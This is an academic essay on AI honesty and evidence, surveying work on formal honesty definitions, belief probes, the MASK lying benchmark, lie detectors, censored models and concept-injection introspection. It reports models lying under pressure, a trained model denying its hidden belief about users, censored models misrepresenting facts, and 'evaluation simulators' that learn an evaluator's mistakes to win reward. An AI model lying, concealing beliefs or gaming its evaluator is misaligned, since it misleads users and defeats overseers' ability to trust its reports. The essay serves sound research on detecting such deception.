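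Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add a rule called Consideration. It says that a speaker shouldn't say p if she has reason to believe that the listener, given the stakes, would think her evidence too weak to rely on. Suppose Norma has read the weather report and reasonably believes that it won't rain, though her evidence leaves a 5% chance that it will. She could honestly tell someone wondering whether to take an umbrella that it won't rain. But if Bob asks because he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the wet, she shouldn't tell him that without a warning. The rule helps to explain why the same weather report can be adequate evidence for one listener and inadequate for another, even though Norma's belief is equally justified in both conversations.

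The relevant evidence includes what speakers know about their own habits. Suze tells her friend Jeremy, who is about to decide whether to show his music to a producer, that it is great. She believes this because her wish to please him has drawn her attention to the music's strengths and away from its serious flaws. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think that her evidence supports her belief, but that she shouldn't call the music great without qualification because she knows she tends to flatter people without noticing.

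Whether her evidence supports it depends on the dispute about unnoticed evidence. Under the belief requirement, the flaws Suze overlooked aren't part of her evidence. On H=Pres, they are part of it if she heard them, and perhaps they are on Simion's view too, since it disregards people's biases. If the flaws are part of her evidence, Suze may also break Grice's evidence rule, and it no longer matters whether she knows that she is a flatterer.

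The evidence rule also has a loophole. Suppose the shopkeeper, instead of talking himself out of what his accounts show, leaves them and all the bank's letters unopened. His remaining evidence may then support his claim that he can pay his debts. Consideration helps here because he knows about the letters. A supplier deciding whether to give him credit wouldn't rely on his word if she knew about them too.

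Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply to Evans and colleagues that negligent falsehoods break both the evidence rule and Consideration, so an honest speaker avoids them. They illustrate strategic delusion with Cooper, a detective who wants secrets from a flat-earth society that tests new members with a lie detector. He takes a pill that makes him believe for one evening that the earth is flat, says so sincerely, and gets the secrets. His statement is honest by itself, but it is part of a longer deception he had planned, so a thoroughly honest agent would never have taken the pill.

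The reply works because Cooper had a plan. If training rewards a system for saying something false, its beliefs might change without the system intending them to. There may then be no extended act of deception to condemn. Bright's concern with the process that produces beliefs fits this case better.

Their standard also still depends on what the speaker believes. A general, Orelia, tells her king that they will win a battle because her usual oracle has said so. By their standard, she is honest if she thinks he would want to rely on the oracle, even if it is worthless and he has secretly lost faith in it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues say that honesty depends on whether the speaker *believes* the listener would find the evidence good enough. But the rule itself refers to what the speaker has *reason* to believe, and they fault Norma if she negligently fails to think about Bob's risk. Suppose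 the king had rolled his eyes at every mention of the oracle and Orelia hadn't noticed. She may well have had reason, in the rule's sense, to think he wouldn't rely on it, but by their explanation of the rule she is honest as long as she hasn't drawn that conclusion.

### The most probable answer

Friedl and colleagues give a formal definition that doesn't mention adequate evidence. Suppose someone asks an AI system about a variable Y, such as yesterday's weather, and the system has some observations, o. Its beliefs form a model, A, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. The answer y is honest exactly when, for every possible value z,

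P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = z | o).

If the system gives sunshine a probability of 0.6 and rain and fog 0.2 each, the honest answer is that it was sunny. Under this definition, the honest answer is the system's best guess, even if that guess is improbable. If there are eleven possible values, one with a probability of 0.3 and ten with 0.07 each, the honest answer is one that the system considers 70% likely to be wrong. We wouldn't normally say that the system believed this answer, so the definition is weaker than the belief standard, even though it depends on the system's beliefs. Friedl and colleagues note that someone who asks a question may want the system's degree of confidence instead, and that the definition would then have to change.

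Replacing A with the true model of the world in the same formula gives a version of the information standard. The referee who suspects a bribe ignores his linesmen in model A, so "offside" can be his honest answer. In the true model the linesmen are always right, so the most probable answer is "onside". The evidence standard lies between the two because it uses the probabilities that a reasonable person with his evidence would assign.

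Developers usually can't inspect a system's beliefs directly, so they might reward true answers in the hope of getting honest ones. Friedl and colleagues give some reason to expect this to work. They prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system whose observations settle the answer is truthful exactly when it is honest. Similarly, even a referee with fallible linesmen does best to give his honest opinion if he knows that an infallible video review will reward him for every correct call.

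Developers can make mistakes, though. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty and gets every label right. One system learns to report whether code is correct, and another learns to report what the engineer would say. They give the same 1,000 answers and earn the same reward. Then someone submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. The first system reports that the code is faulty, and the second reports that it is correct. Friedl and colleagues call the second an evaluation simulator.

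They prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable systems may produce an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, repeating those mistakes earns more reward than honesty, and every fully capable system is an evaluation simulator. The proofs don't establish how likely the first outcome is, or whether developers could do better by looking at how a system works inside.

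Rewarding answers that fit the evidence wouldn't avoid the problem, because people can also be wrong about what evidence supports. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its laser measurements to a human operator. She can see all the measurements behind the drone's answer but can't interpret them, so the drone may identify the shapes around it much better than she can. She therefore can't tell whether the measurements support its answer.

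### Honesty or reliability?

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that the concept of honesty applies to every AI system, because they tie it to trust. We can rely on ropes and alarm clocks, but trusting someone is a way of treating them as a person. They illustrate the difference with Annette Baier's remark that Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might be disappointed if he slept in but not "let down by him". On this view, honesty would apply only to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", which is meant to have no agency, could be neither honest nor dishonest, and its designers should talk about its reliability instead, as they would with a calculator.

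Friedl and Ward, who co-wrote both papers, say in the other one that its results also apply to systems like Bengio's. They can hold both views only if the formal definition uses "honest" in a thinner sense that has nothing to do with trust.

Even if the objection is right that a system without beliefs or agency can't be honest, we can still ask whether its statements fit its evidence, as well as how often they are true. A program that forecast "no rain tomorrow" every day in a desert might be right on 360 days out of 365. If its own instruments showed a storm approaching, the same forecast would go against its evidence, although its record would still be excellent. We can apply the evidence standard without assuming that the program believes anything. We would identify what was available to it under some access condition, work out what that supports, and compare the result with the forecast.

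However, a program that can't believe anything may, like the thermostat, have no evidence of its own. Every forecast it makes, including the good ones, would then fail the evidence standard. To avoid this result, we can ask whether a competent person with the same material would have adequate support for the forecast. We would then be judging the program's statements by what is evidence for us. We can apply this standard to test logs and instrument readings, which people know how to interpret, but not yet to the drone's measurements.

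Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp go further, arguing that artefacts have functions that come with norms, so a tool can be trustworthy by fulfilling its obligations. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues aren't convinced that a tool can have obligations. But the evidence standard doesn't require the forecasting program to have any, because a person chooses to publish its forecasts. If she knows that the program doesn't use its instruments and she tells Bob that it won't rain on his hike, then she, rather than the program, is being dishonest.

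## Beliefs and evidence in language models

A language model is a program that works out which words are likely to come next in a text. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes what happens when someone asks a model "Who directed Fight Club?" The program splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then recalculates these lists so that each one reflects the tokens around it. The program then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and draws one at random according to those probabilities. If it draws "David", it adds "David" to the text and repeats the calculation, and may then draw "Fincher".

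A language model can hold information in five places. The first is its input text, which may include documents as well as the user's question. The second is its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how its layers calculate. Developers adjust the weights during training until the model predicts a huge body of text well. The third is its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates from a particular text. The fourth is its output probabilities, and the fifth, in many recent models, is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

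### Which of this would be the model's evidence?

Suppose a user pastes in an email about the cancellation of the 8.15 train and asks a model when to leave for work. On the bare-information account, the email is evidence that the train is cancelled, and so are any activations that depend on the email's content. The model's weights also carry information, such as who directed *Fight Club*. If someone else had directed it, the training text would have been different, and so would the weights.

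On E=K, the model has the cancellation as evidence only if the model knows about the cancellation. If knowing requires believing, we must first settle whether the model has beliefs. If it does, it is natural to think that its weights store what it knows all the time and its activations represent what it is currently thinking.

The quasi-justificatory account needs a state that presents something as true without being a belief. The email is like the fuel gauge rather than the driver's experience of it. The activations that the email produces are a better candidate, but they must do more than encode the sentence. The same words could appear in a novel or after "suppose that", and a state that was the same in those cases as in the email wouldn't present the cancellation as true. The weights don't present anything until the program runs. They are more like the sleeping birdwatcher's disposition,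 which makes it seem to him when he wakes that he saw a goldfinch.

| Where the information is | E=K | Quasi-justificatory account | Bare-information account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in front of the model | if the model knows what it says | only through the activations it produces | yes |
| Weights | if they store knowledge | no | yes |
| Activations | if they amount to knowing something | if they present something as true | yes |
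| Output probabilities | only if the model knows what they are | no | yes |
| Written reasoning | if the model knows what it says | only through the activations it produces | yes |

The entries in the last column assume that the state varies with the facts in question. Output probabilities are an odd case, because the program running the model draws a token from them and feeds only that token back to the model. An engineer can use the probabilities as a sign of whether the answer is right, but the model never receives them as text. The model does receive its written reasoning, so it can use that reasoning much as a person uses notes.

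### Early arguments and early probes

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. If we said that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda, we wouldn't mean it literally. Emily Bender and colleagues had called such models "stochastic parrots", which stitch words together without reference to meaning.

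In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) replied that a system may need to track the truth to do something else well. Someone whose job is to complete sentences about films will do better if she knows who directed them. So a model could be trained for prediction and still have beliefs, and whether it does is largely an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly defend the view that models represent the world, answering the objection that they rely only on memorisation and shallow shortcuts.

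Levinstein and Herrmann were much less impressed by attempts to measure beliefs. A probe is a small program that takes a model's activations as input and predicts whether the model is processing a true or a false sentence. They trained probes on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, using sentences labelled true or false on topics such as animals, cities and companies. When they tested each probe on a topic it hadn't been trained on, it was right between 69% and 97% of the time. Then they inserted negations, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 56%, and five of the six results were worse than guessing. Adding negated sentences to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 63%.

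They also tested a method that uses no labels. It trains a probe to assign probabilities to a sentence and its negation so that the two add up to 1, with one close to 1 and the other close to 0. Their probes met this condition but were right only 50–57% of the time, usually because they had learned to detect the word "not".

Better training data might fix that, but Levinstein and Herrmann had a more general objection. If the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed is 0.6, then the probability that it is false or not commonly believed is 0.4, and these also add up to 1. A probe could therefore be coherent while tracking what most people think. Accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe measures beliefs either. If your uncle is always wrong about shares, you can make good forecasts by reversing his. Your forecasts depend entirely on what he tells you, but they aren't his beliefs,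 since he buys shares according to his own forecasts.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, went on to propose four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like. As *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains them, the state should be accurate where we'd expect the model to get things right, it should be coherent, one way of reading it should work across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. The uncle's case shows why use matters. Use also separates belief from bare information, such as the information in a tree's rings, which the tree doesn't use to decide anything.

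### Degrees of confidence

A model might also have degrees of confidence. In 2024, Keeling and Street thought this plausible but found the evidence inconclusive, and they doubted that anyone could measure a model's confidence reliably. Researchers were trying to measure it by asking the model how confident it was, by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gave each answer, or by looking at the output probability of a word such as "True".

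Each method has a problem. A reported confidence is the result of a random draw, so the model might have reported a different one. The other two methods depend on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. If the model's raw score for token k is x_k, its probability at temperature T is

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T).

Suppose "True" and "False" are the only options and "True" has a probability of 75% at a temperature of 1. Its probability is 90% at a temperature of 0.5 and 63% at a temperature of 2. The model's confidence presumably doesn't change when a user adjusts the temperature. Keeling and Street suggested using the temperature from training, which is usually 1, but they still saw no positive reason to think that frequencies of answers reveal confidence. Output probabilities are also assigned to tokens, whereas confidence is in a proposition.

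Later work has looked at whether a model's answers and decisions fit together. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tried to predict a model's answers to some of the questions from its answers to the others, on the assumption that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind them all. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was

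log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

with β above 0, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely.

For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the areas and tested it on the third. Weaker models were less coherent and often needed a higher z to choose "yes" when the same choice was framed as a bet.

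This answers part of Keeling and Street's worry about reported confidence. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The stated probabilities may still be inconsistent with each other. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research suggesting that models' reported confidence violates basic axioms of probability. But we can predict behavior from inconsistent probabilities, for example that a person who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance will take an umbrella.

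Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times before asking for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. If these are beliefs, some of them belong to a particular conversation and not to the model in general. Some evidence also belongs to a particular conversation. The email about the train appears in only one conversation, whereas all conversations share the weights.

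### How the MASK benchmark separates honesty from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, objected that many supposed tests of honesty measure how much a model knows. Their test has 1,500 examples, each about a factual proposition. To find out what a model believes, they ask about the proposition three times in a neutral way, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions. One of the questions is whether you can find living woolly mammoths in San Diego Zoo. If the model's answers agree, the researchers treat them as its belief.

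Ren and colleagues then give the model a reason to say something false, such as an employer to protect or a draft to finish that already contains a falsehood. A second model extracts what the first claimed under this pressure, and if the claim contradicts the belief, they count it as a lie. They don't test separately for an intention to deceive, because they wrote the prompts so that someone would plausibly be deceived. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts. A model that sincerely answered "yes" about the mammoths and kept to that answer under pressure would be honest but inaccurate.

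They tested 30 models and list rates of lying for ten, ranging from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. No model they show was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. The remaining examples, neither lies nor explicitly honest, were evasions or cases without a clear belief. Models that took more computing power to train tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). When they took GPT-4o out of the role it had been playing and asked whether its statement was true, its answers matched their verdicts 83.6% of the time.

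Some newer models do much better. The best scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which measures the percentage of examples without a lie, are about 96%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarises Anthropic's own 2026 tests, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews results for seven newer models. Most continue the old pattern of greater accuracy without greater honesty, but two are very accurate and much more honest than the trend predicts.

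These scores are hard to interpret because the test counts a model as lying only if its answers indicate a consistent belief. A program that answered every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin would give the same direct answer three times with probability 1/4, and its answers to both related questions would agree with that answer with probability 1/4. It would then contradict itself under pressure half the time. The test would therefore count it as lying on 1 example in 32, for an honesty score of about 97%. Its accuracy score would be low, since the original scoring counts a missing belief as inaccurate. But Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the honesty score.

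Ren and colleagues elicit no belief in about 27% of the examples. In these, the prompt privately gives the model a fact and encourages it to tell the user a different story. Ren and colleagues assume that the model knows the fact because it is in the prompt. So although the benchmark officially measures honesty by belief, in these examples it compares what the model says with the material it was given, which is very close to the evidence standard.

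### Do consistent answers show belief?

Getting the same answer from a language model three times shows only that the information is stable, since an encyclopedia also gives the same answer every time you open it. Related questions are a better test of belief, because an encyclopedia doesn't combine its entries to answer them. Ren and colleagues point out that a model which believes Paris is the capital of France will also use this when someone in the south asks for directions to the capital.

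Smolin and Wilder's test is even more demanding, but a program much simpler than a language model could pass part of it. The program could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease and answer all 16 questions by comparing that risk with various thresholds. One number would predict its behaviour almost perfectly, but few people would say that the program believed the patient was ill. The program would be useless at Werewolf, whereas the best models succeed across unrelated subjects, which is some reason to treat them differently. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. The denial is harder to justify if, as Schwitzgebel thinks, believing is mostly a matter of how one behaves and would behave.

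The same problem arises in deciding whether a false statement is a lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a model's reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, warn that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the false belief. A model trained to say that the sky is green may not be lying either, since it may have come to believe the claim or just acquired a reflex.

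Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore trained models whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief. One model treats every user as female. When a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model reasons that the user is a woman and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. If the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it reasons that it should deny knowing and replies that it has no information about their gender.

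The trained assumption guides both reasoning and action in a task unrelated to reporting it, as we'd expect a belief to. But the model would assume the same thing about a man, so its assumption carries no information about the user's gender. On the bare-information account, the model's denial is therefore true. If the model has a belief here, it is like Clarence, who was sure for no reason that he would be president, and on E=K it has no evidence about the user's gender.

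Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on these models. The three that relied on activations or output probabilities had median accuracies of 81–85% when the original models were instructed to lie, but 50–65% on the trained models. The fourth, which used the models' written reasoning, reached 82%, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They admit that this is somewhat circular, because confirming what a model believes is already a kind of lie detection.

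### What censored models can be made to say

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models whose developers trained them to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions, picked the 100 that one of the censored models answered least accurately, and kept 90 for the test. They also used an uncensored model to compile over 1,500 facts that good answers could mention, and another to check them. They collected ten answers to each question and counted a fact as recovered if more of those answers stated it than contradicted it.

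Under ordinary questioning, the answers of one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, included 26% of the facts. After further training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, they included 73%. Since that training contained none of the facts, they must already have been in the weights. Two methods that needed no training also helped a lot. One put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the new question. The other replaced the conversational format with a text for the model to continue, in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to speak. Both also worked on larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, though no method removed every falsehood.

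The bare-information account counts these facts as evidence in the model even before anyone recovers them. It also counts any other fact that someone could decode from the weights, however hard the decoding, so it doesn't identify which information was available to the model when it answered.

On the view that evidence is knowledge (E=K), the facts are the model's evidence if it knows them. Radford's examinee, who writes down correct dates but thinks he is guessing, is a partial precedent for knowledge that hardly shows. But he doesn't insist on wrong answers, as the model does. If the model has beliefs, it may know the facts and lie about them. It may also have no settled view and produce whatever suits the character it is playing. The text about an "Unbiased AI" also prompted it to write what a censored AI would say, and its ability to give both kinds of answer fits either description.

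On the quasi-justificatory account, what matters is whether anything in the model presents the facts as true while the model denies them. Casademunt and colleagues found that probes could often pick out the false answers, and they take this as a sign that the model represents those answers as false. This is suggestive, but they trained the probes on pairs in which the model gave the same answer after being told to be accurate and after being told to be inaccurate. The probes may therefore detect the circumstances in which models say false things rather than the falsity of a particular claim.

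If a fact must also be available to the model, the methods of recovering it aren't equally good evidence. The 73% comes from a model with altered weights, so it may show only that the original could have gained access to the facts, as therapy might restore a childhood memory. The 16 questions leave the weights alone, so they show that the unaltered model could use the facts in a slightly different setting. Stronger evidence comes from Casademunt and colleagues, who showed a censored model one of its own answers as though another model had written it. The censored model judged the answer's accuracy nearly as well as an uncensored model did, so it could apply what it had stored to a claim it had made. The smaller model did badly when asked directly whether its last answer was inaccurate, and said yes more often after true answers than after false ones.

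### How confidence responds to evidence in the prompt

The text in front of a model looks like the easiest case, since the model processes all of it. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether models respond to such text as they should. On the Bayesian view they adopt, evidence for a hypothesis should raise one's confidence in it, evidence against it should lower it, and an irrelevant passage should make no difference. They asked two OpenAI models questions with various passages attached, and had them state an answer and how confident they were of it. These are the averages for school science questions:

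| Passage supplied | GPT-3.5-turbo: confidence | GPT-3.5-turbo: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 67% | 93% | 73% |
| True and relevant | 94% | 84% | 99% | 92% |
| Conflicting with the truth | 83% | 57% | 88% | 68% |
| True and conflicting sentences together | 95% | 85% | 98% | 91% |
| Irrelevant | 71% | 53% | 86% | 70% |
| Right answer from a guess or vague memory | 84% | 85% | 90% | 88% |

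True passages had the right effect. Irrelevant passages lowered confidence when they should have left it unchanged, and made GPT-3.5-turbo less accurate. Adding false sentences to true ones did almost no harm. The models readily adopted answers that the passage presented as guesses, but did not become more confident of them.

Conflicting passages didn't reliably reduce the models' confidence, which Kim and colleagues count as a failure. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence rose from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. But the models were reporting confidence in whatever answer they gave. A reader who trusts a misleading passage should switch to the wrong answer and be more confident of it, so a rise in confidence isn't necessarily irrational. To test the Bayesian rule, one would have to measure confidence in the same hypothesis before and after the passage.

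The irrelevant passages don't have this problem, and they also bear on access. They changed the models' answers but carried no information about the question, which is another reason not to treat everything that influences an answer as evidence.

### Does the evidence standard avoid the dispute about belief?

Suppose the model with the email replies that the user should leave at 7.50 to catch the 8.15. On the belief standard, we can't call this honest or dishonest until we know whether the model believes that the train is running. The evidence standard needs an access condition to establish that the model had the email as evidence, even though anyone can read the email. Suppose the email is on page 400 of a long document, and the model would give the same answer if someone deleted it. The model is then in the same situation as the distracted driver, and being somewhere in the text is as doubtful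 an access condition as being somewhere in the visual field.

Availability to reasoning is the most promising condition for language models, and we can test for it. We can remove the email, or change the time of the train, and see whether the model's advice changes. We can also see whether it uses the cancellation in tasks nobody mentioned, such as drafting an apology to the user's manager. As with the car manufacturer, though, the better a model does on such tests, the harder it is to deny that it believes the train is cancelled. Someone who still denies this will probably treat the model like the thermostat, and deny that the email is evidence *for the model*. So for questions about the model's own evidence, the standard only moves the dispute about belief to the access condition.

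It still helps in practice to ask whether a given model could use a given piece of information, rather than whether models have beliefs, because researchers who disagree about belief can agree on the results. We can also judge the model's answer, like the forecasting program's, by what counts as evidence for us. By that standard the answer was a mistake, since a competent person who had read the email wouldn't have sent anyone to catch the 8.15.

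We can read emails, test logs and written reasoning directly, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way, so for stored facts we depend on what the model can be brought to produce. An auditor who suspects that a model is censored can show it its own denial, attributed to someone else, and compare its verdict with what it told the user. If the model rejects the denial, she has good grounds for saying that its answer to the user went against information it could use, whether or not it believed that information.

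## Judging what an AI system says about itself

When an AI agent rewriting a program says it is unsure whether its last change works, we can ask whether the agent has evidence that it is unsure, and whether its saying so is evidence for us. With people the answers usually go together. Someone who tells you she has a headache has evidence of it, and by telling you she gives you some. But a laptop's battery icon is good evidence for the owner of how much charge is left, although hardly anyone would say that the laptop has evidence about its battery. Similarly, the blindsight patient DB's guesses were evidence for the experimenters before they were evidence for him. Conversely, a system might have excellent evidence that it is in some state, but if its developers trained it to deny this whatever happens, its denial is evidence only about the training.

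A report can be evidence for us even if it means nothing. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) distinguish between a system that has content and one that is simply evidence of some sort. Alfred, their imaginary sceptic who builds AI systems, says that a credit score of 550 means nothing in itself, and that a bank should consider it only because reliable software produced it. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a perverse programmer who makes a mole-checking program print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" where it would have printed a 73% chance of malignancy. A doctor who knew about the change could still use the printout to decide whether to operate. Cappelen and Dever don't share Alfred's view, but they admit that they haven't refuted it. If he is right, a model that prints "I am unsure" asserts nothing, so it can't be honest or dishonest, but we can still ask whether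 it prints those words more often in one state than in another.

### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet to demonstrate introspection.

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description causally depends on the state, so that if the state were different, the description would be too.
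- Internality: this dependence doesn't run through the model's own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model has registered a fact about its state before or while reporting it, so that the report isn't just the state spilling into words.

A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is accurate, but Lindsey counts the statement as ungrounded if the model says so only because of its training. A model that infers from its own strange replies that someone has bypassed its safety training fails the internality criterion. To illustrate the last criterion, Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the next word is "love". It could give this answer without having represented the fact that it was thinking about love until it said so.

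A report can be useful to us without meeting all four criteria. The ungrounded statement about being a transformer is good evidence for a user because the developers knew what they had built. If a model infers its state from its own transcript, we may learn something from the inference, but the model has no better evidence than anyone else who reads the transcript. The last criterion comes closest to testing whether the system has evidence about its own state. On the quasi-justificatory account, the system would need something inside it that presents it as being in that state, and a tendency to say "love" doesn't do that. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this criterion.

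### Planting a concept

Conversation alone can't establish grounding, because a model that has read a great deal of human introspection can imitate it. Lindsey therefore changes the model's state and keeps the text the same. The experiment, which Lindsey calls concept injection, goes as follows:

1. Choose a word, such as "bread", and record the model's activations just before it answers the request "Tell me about bread."
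2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. This leaves a list of numbers that represents bread.
3. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. Multiply the list by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at one layer while the model processes the question and answers.
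5. Run other trials without the addition, to see how often the model claims to detect something that isn't there.

Lindsey used 50 words. An answer counted as a success only if it made sense and said that there was an injected thought before naming the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything. Injection also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

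These figures make a successful report much better evidence than a denial. Zero false alarms in 100 trials suggests a true false-alarm rate below about 3%. Even at 3%, the model would be about seven times as likely to make such a report when there was an injection as when there wasn't. But it fails to make one in 80% of injected trials. If half of all trials include an injection, the absence of such a report lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

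In one odd failure, after an injection of the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Although the denial was false, the answer depended on the injected concept, so it was evidence of the injection for anyone who knew what to look for.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have consulted its earlier state, as a person might consult her memory of what she meant to say. But Lindsey had chosen the word, so the planted concept was misleading evidence about where the word came from.

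### Detecting something without identifying it

Lindsey's scoring combines detecting an injection with naming the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated the two in much larger experiments with 821 concepts and two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of the injections and named between 1% and 14% of the concepts correctly. Llama detected between 4% and 32% and named between 1% and 13%. Neither model had any false alarms, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

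Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect it to guess something related, such as "toast" for "bread". In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald made the model appear to say the injected word before the question. This raised correct identification by up to 18 percentage points and detection by at most 11, still without false alarms. They conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then work out or make up what it was.

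*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that process both images and text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection in 61% of trials where a concept was injected, in 9% where random numbers were injected, and in none where nothing was injected. It named the concept in only 3.3% of trials, less often than when the concept was injected but the model wasn't asked about its thoughts. The gap isn't universal, because Gemma-3-27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts.

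A model like Qwen may therefore have evidence that something has altered its processing without having evidence that the alteration concerns bread. The driver would be in a similar position if an unfamiliar warning light came on. The bread concept carries information about bread, and a researcher can recover it, but the model's answer doesn't depend on that information. When such a model says it senses an injected thought about apples, its report may give us good evidence that a thought was injected but no evidence that the thought was about apples.

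Even a model's report that it has received an injected thought needs careful interpretation. Lederman and Mahowald found that at many layers, injection made Qwen just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so some of the effect remains, but a simple test for a general tendency to say "yes" would have missed the problem.

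Researchers also disagree about whether detecting an anomaly is introspection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) raises the possibility that it isn't, because models can't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a change to their input. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that it still counts if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. A report's value as evidence depends less on whether it counts as introspection than on what else could have led the model to report an anomaly.

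### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model sometimes says "no" even when its internal calculations favour "yes". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, and stopped injecting them before asking about them. The model could detect an injection only through the traces left in its stored record of that exchange. When they asked only whether there had been an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When they added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

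They then converted the activations at each of the model's 64 layers into output probabilities, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 and dropped sharply in the final two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than it was without an injection.

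A researcher calculated these intermediate probabilities, and the model never receives them as text, so they don't show that the model knew and kept quiet. The injection also changed answers to factual questions that confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty. General uncertainty can't explain all of it, however, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could partly recover which of nine concepts they had injected. With the explanatory document, the model's choices from a list carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept.

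The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B. The model's accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, fell from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing its answers would therefore have been more accurate than believing them, and a "no" was evidence of an injection. This is easier to accept if, like Alfred, we separate what an output is evidence for from what its words mean.

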